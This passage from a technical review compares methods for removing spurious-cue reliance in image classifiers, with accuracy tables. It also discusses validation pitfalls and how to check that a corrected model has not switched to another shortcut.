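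### A comparison with scarce data

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five corrections on the datasets they had used to test SpRAy. Four datasets again came in two versions, a symmetric one with two small groups and an asymmetric one with a single small group. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, and each small group had 8 training and 2 validation images. The follicle dataset had 1,507 images, with at least 93 training images per group. Delzer and Bender trained one network for each of the nine settings, applied every correction to it, and measured average group accuracy on new images. For the results below, every method except CFKD had the true group labels.

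| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
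| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

On average, the three explanation-based methods did better than the two that used only group labels. CFKD had the highest score in six settings, and it was the only method that substantially improved the hair-colour classifiers, which used gender as a cue. In worst-group accuracy, though, CFKD beat RR-ClArC by only 3 points, and P-ClArC did no better than Group DRO.

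The asymmetric version of Camelyon17, which contains images of tissue with and without cancer, is an exception. Reweighting performed best, followed closely by P-ClArC and Group DRO. CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The counterfactuals looked plausible to Delzer and Bender, and they could not find the cause of the drop. They note that judging such images requires expert knowledge of tissue.

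They then repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy, which produced usable labels in only five of the nine settings. These are the means for those five:

| Labels | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 85.0 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 71.0 | 69.6 |
| From SpRAy | 85.0 | 75.8 | 74.3 | 70.2 | 65.7 |

CFKD scores the same because it doesn't use group labels. The other methods lost between 1 and 4 points on average, but some losses were much larger. On the follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction. In the other four settings, a developer without true labels could not have used these methods.

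### Advantages that CFKD had

CFKD's teacher in these experiments was a network trained on data in which the cue did not predict the label, so CFKD used information that the other methods lacked. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such a teacher is unsuitable for real use, since anyone who had the unbiased data should simply train on it. In one of their experiments, a human teacher did about as well as the network, but this result may not carry over to tasks where experts find altered images hard to judge.

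A human teacher would also have to judge many counterfactuals. Delzer and Bender generated four for each training and validation image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images. Labelling the cue in the original images would take only 1,000 judgments, but the person would first have to know what the cue was. Bender and colleagues suggest grouping similar counterfactuals so that an expert can reject a whole cluster at once. CFKD also needed the most computation of the five methods.

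Reweighting, by contrast, was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on examples the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. In most settings, this left only 32 images, 8 per group, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that reusing training images probably made reweighting less effective. They also applied Group DRO to networks that were already biased, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

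Bender developed CFKD. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, which both authors worked on. Their involvement in CFKD doesn't invalidate the comparison, and they tuned the two ClArC methods much more extensively than CFKD. But an independent team should repeat the comparison with human teachers and several networks per setting.

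The comparison between RR-ClArC and the two methods that don't use explanations is fairer, since all three had the same labels and data. RR-ClArC's mean was 7.6 points higher than Group DRO's, which is reasonable evidence that a concept vector can help when minority examples are scarce. CFKD's larger lead may come more from the new minority images than from the explanation itself.

### Results with more minority examples

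The advantage of explanation-based methods shrinks when there are more minority examples. On the follicle data, where reweighting had 93 images per group, it scored 82.7% and CFKD scored 83.9%. Reweighting had the higher worst-group accuracy, at 70.8% against 66.7%. The test set had only about 150 images, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The hair-colour task allows a rougher comparison. With 8 training images in the smallest group, reweighting and Group DRO had worst-group accuracies of 36% to 43%, while CFKD reached 52.1% and 67.9% in the two versions. In published results, methods that use group labels reach 81% to 89% when trained on the full CelebA training set, where the smallest group has 1,387 images. The full set is also far larger overall, so the size of the smallest group doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, a developer who knows the cue and can collect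 a few hundred more minority examples should probably do so before trying a more elaborate correction.

### Tuning when the validation data share the bias

Most corrections have settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or the layer for a concept vector. Developers usually keep the settings with the highest accuracy on validation data. If the cue also predicts the label in that data, this choice favours models that still use the cue.

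Measuring average group accuracy requires group labels and enough examples from each group. If a group has only two validation images, one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A model that recognises only 30% of a minority group has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one will score 100% on that group.

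Delzer and Bender ran into this problem repeatedly. On the asymmetric hair-colour task, P-ClArC did best on new images when they applied it at the sixth layer, but best on the validation images when they applied it at the first. With SpRAy's labels for the follicles, RR-ClArC's validation scores had almost no relation to its accuracy on new images. Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because it had only one setting to tune, which left fewer chances to pick a model that scored well on the validation images by luck.

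Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ1, the strength of their penalty, until the penalty is about as large as the loss for wrong answers, rather than choosing it by validation accuracy. In their tests, a λ1 that was off by a factor of ten made little difference. CFKD uses feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals from the validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. This measure needs no group labels, but it is only as reliable as the teacher.

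### Verifying a correction

The most direct check is to measure the model's accuracy for each group on images not used in training or tuning. Some of these should come from a different source, such as another hospital. Developers should also repeat the insertion and removal tests that confirmed the bias, and compare accuracy on images with and without the cue, as Dreyer and colleagues did.

They also measured TCAV scores after each correction, aiming for 0.5. In one network, training with the input penalty lowered the timestamp's score from 1.00 to 0.08, so the timestamp now almost always counted against the class. Someone who checked only that the timestamp no longer raised the class score would have missed this.

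A corrected model may also have switched to a second cue. Ross and colleagues showed this with small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. When they penalised its use of the corners, it switched to the top row. Both rules were valid, but a network could also switch from one spurious cue to another. Penalties on protected attributes can have the same result. The income model gave more weight to marital status after retraining had removed the influence of sex.

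Suppose a hospital's X-rays carry two marks that always appear together, and developers penalise only the model's use of the first. The model can switch to the second, and adding or removing the first mark will then not change its prediction. Testing on real images of sick patients without the first mark would expose the problem, because these images also lack the second mark and the model would classify them as healthy. Such a test might not reveal a second cue that is unrelated to the first.

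Developers should therefore search the corrected model for unknown cues again, using new heatmaps or counterfactuals, and test any they find. They can also use what Ross and colleagues call "find-another-explanation", in which they train a model, penalise the inputs with the largest gradients, train another model, and repeat this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then compares the models' explanations. On the digits with grey squares, the second model was as accurate as one trained without squares, although nobody had marked the squares. In some cases, the last models began to use the squares again, so later rounds are not necessarily better.

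Delzer and Bender measured accuracy only for groups defined by the cues they had planned, so it is unknown whether any of the corrected networks came to rely on the black bar or the background colours that SpRAy had also found.
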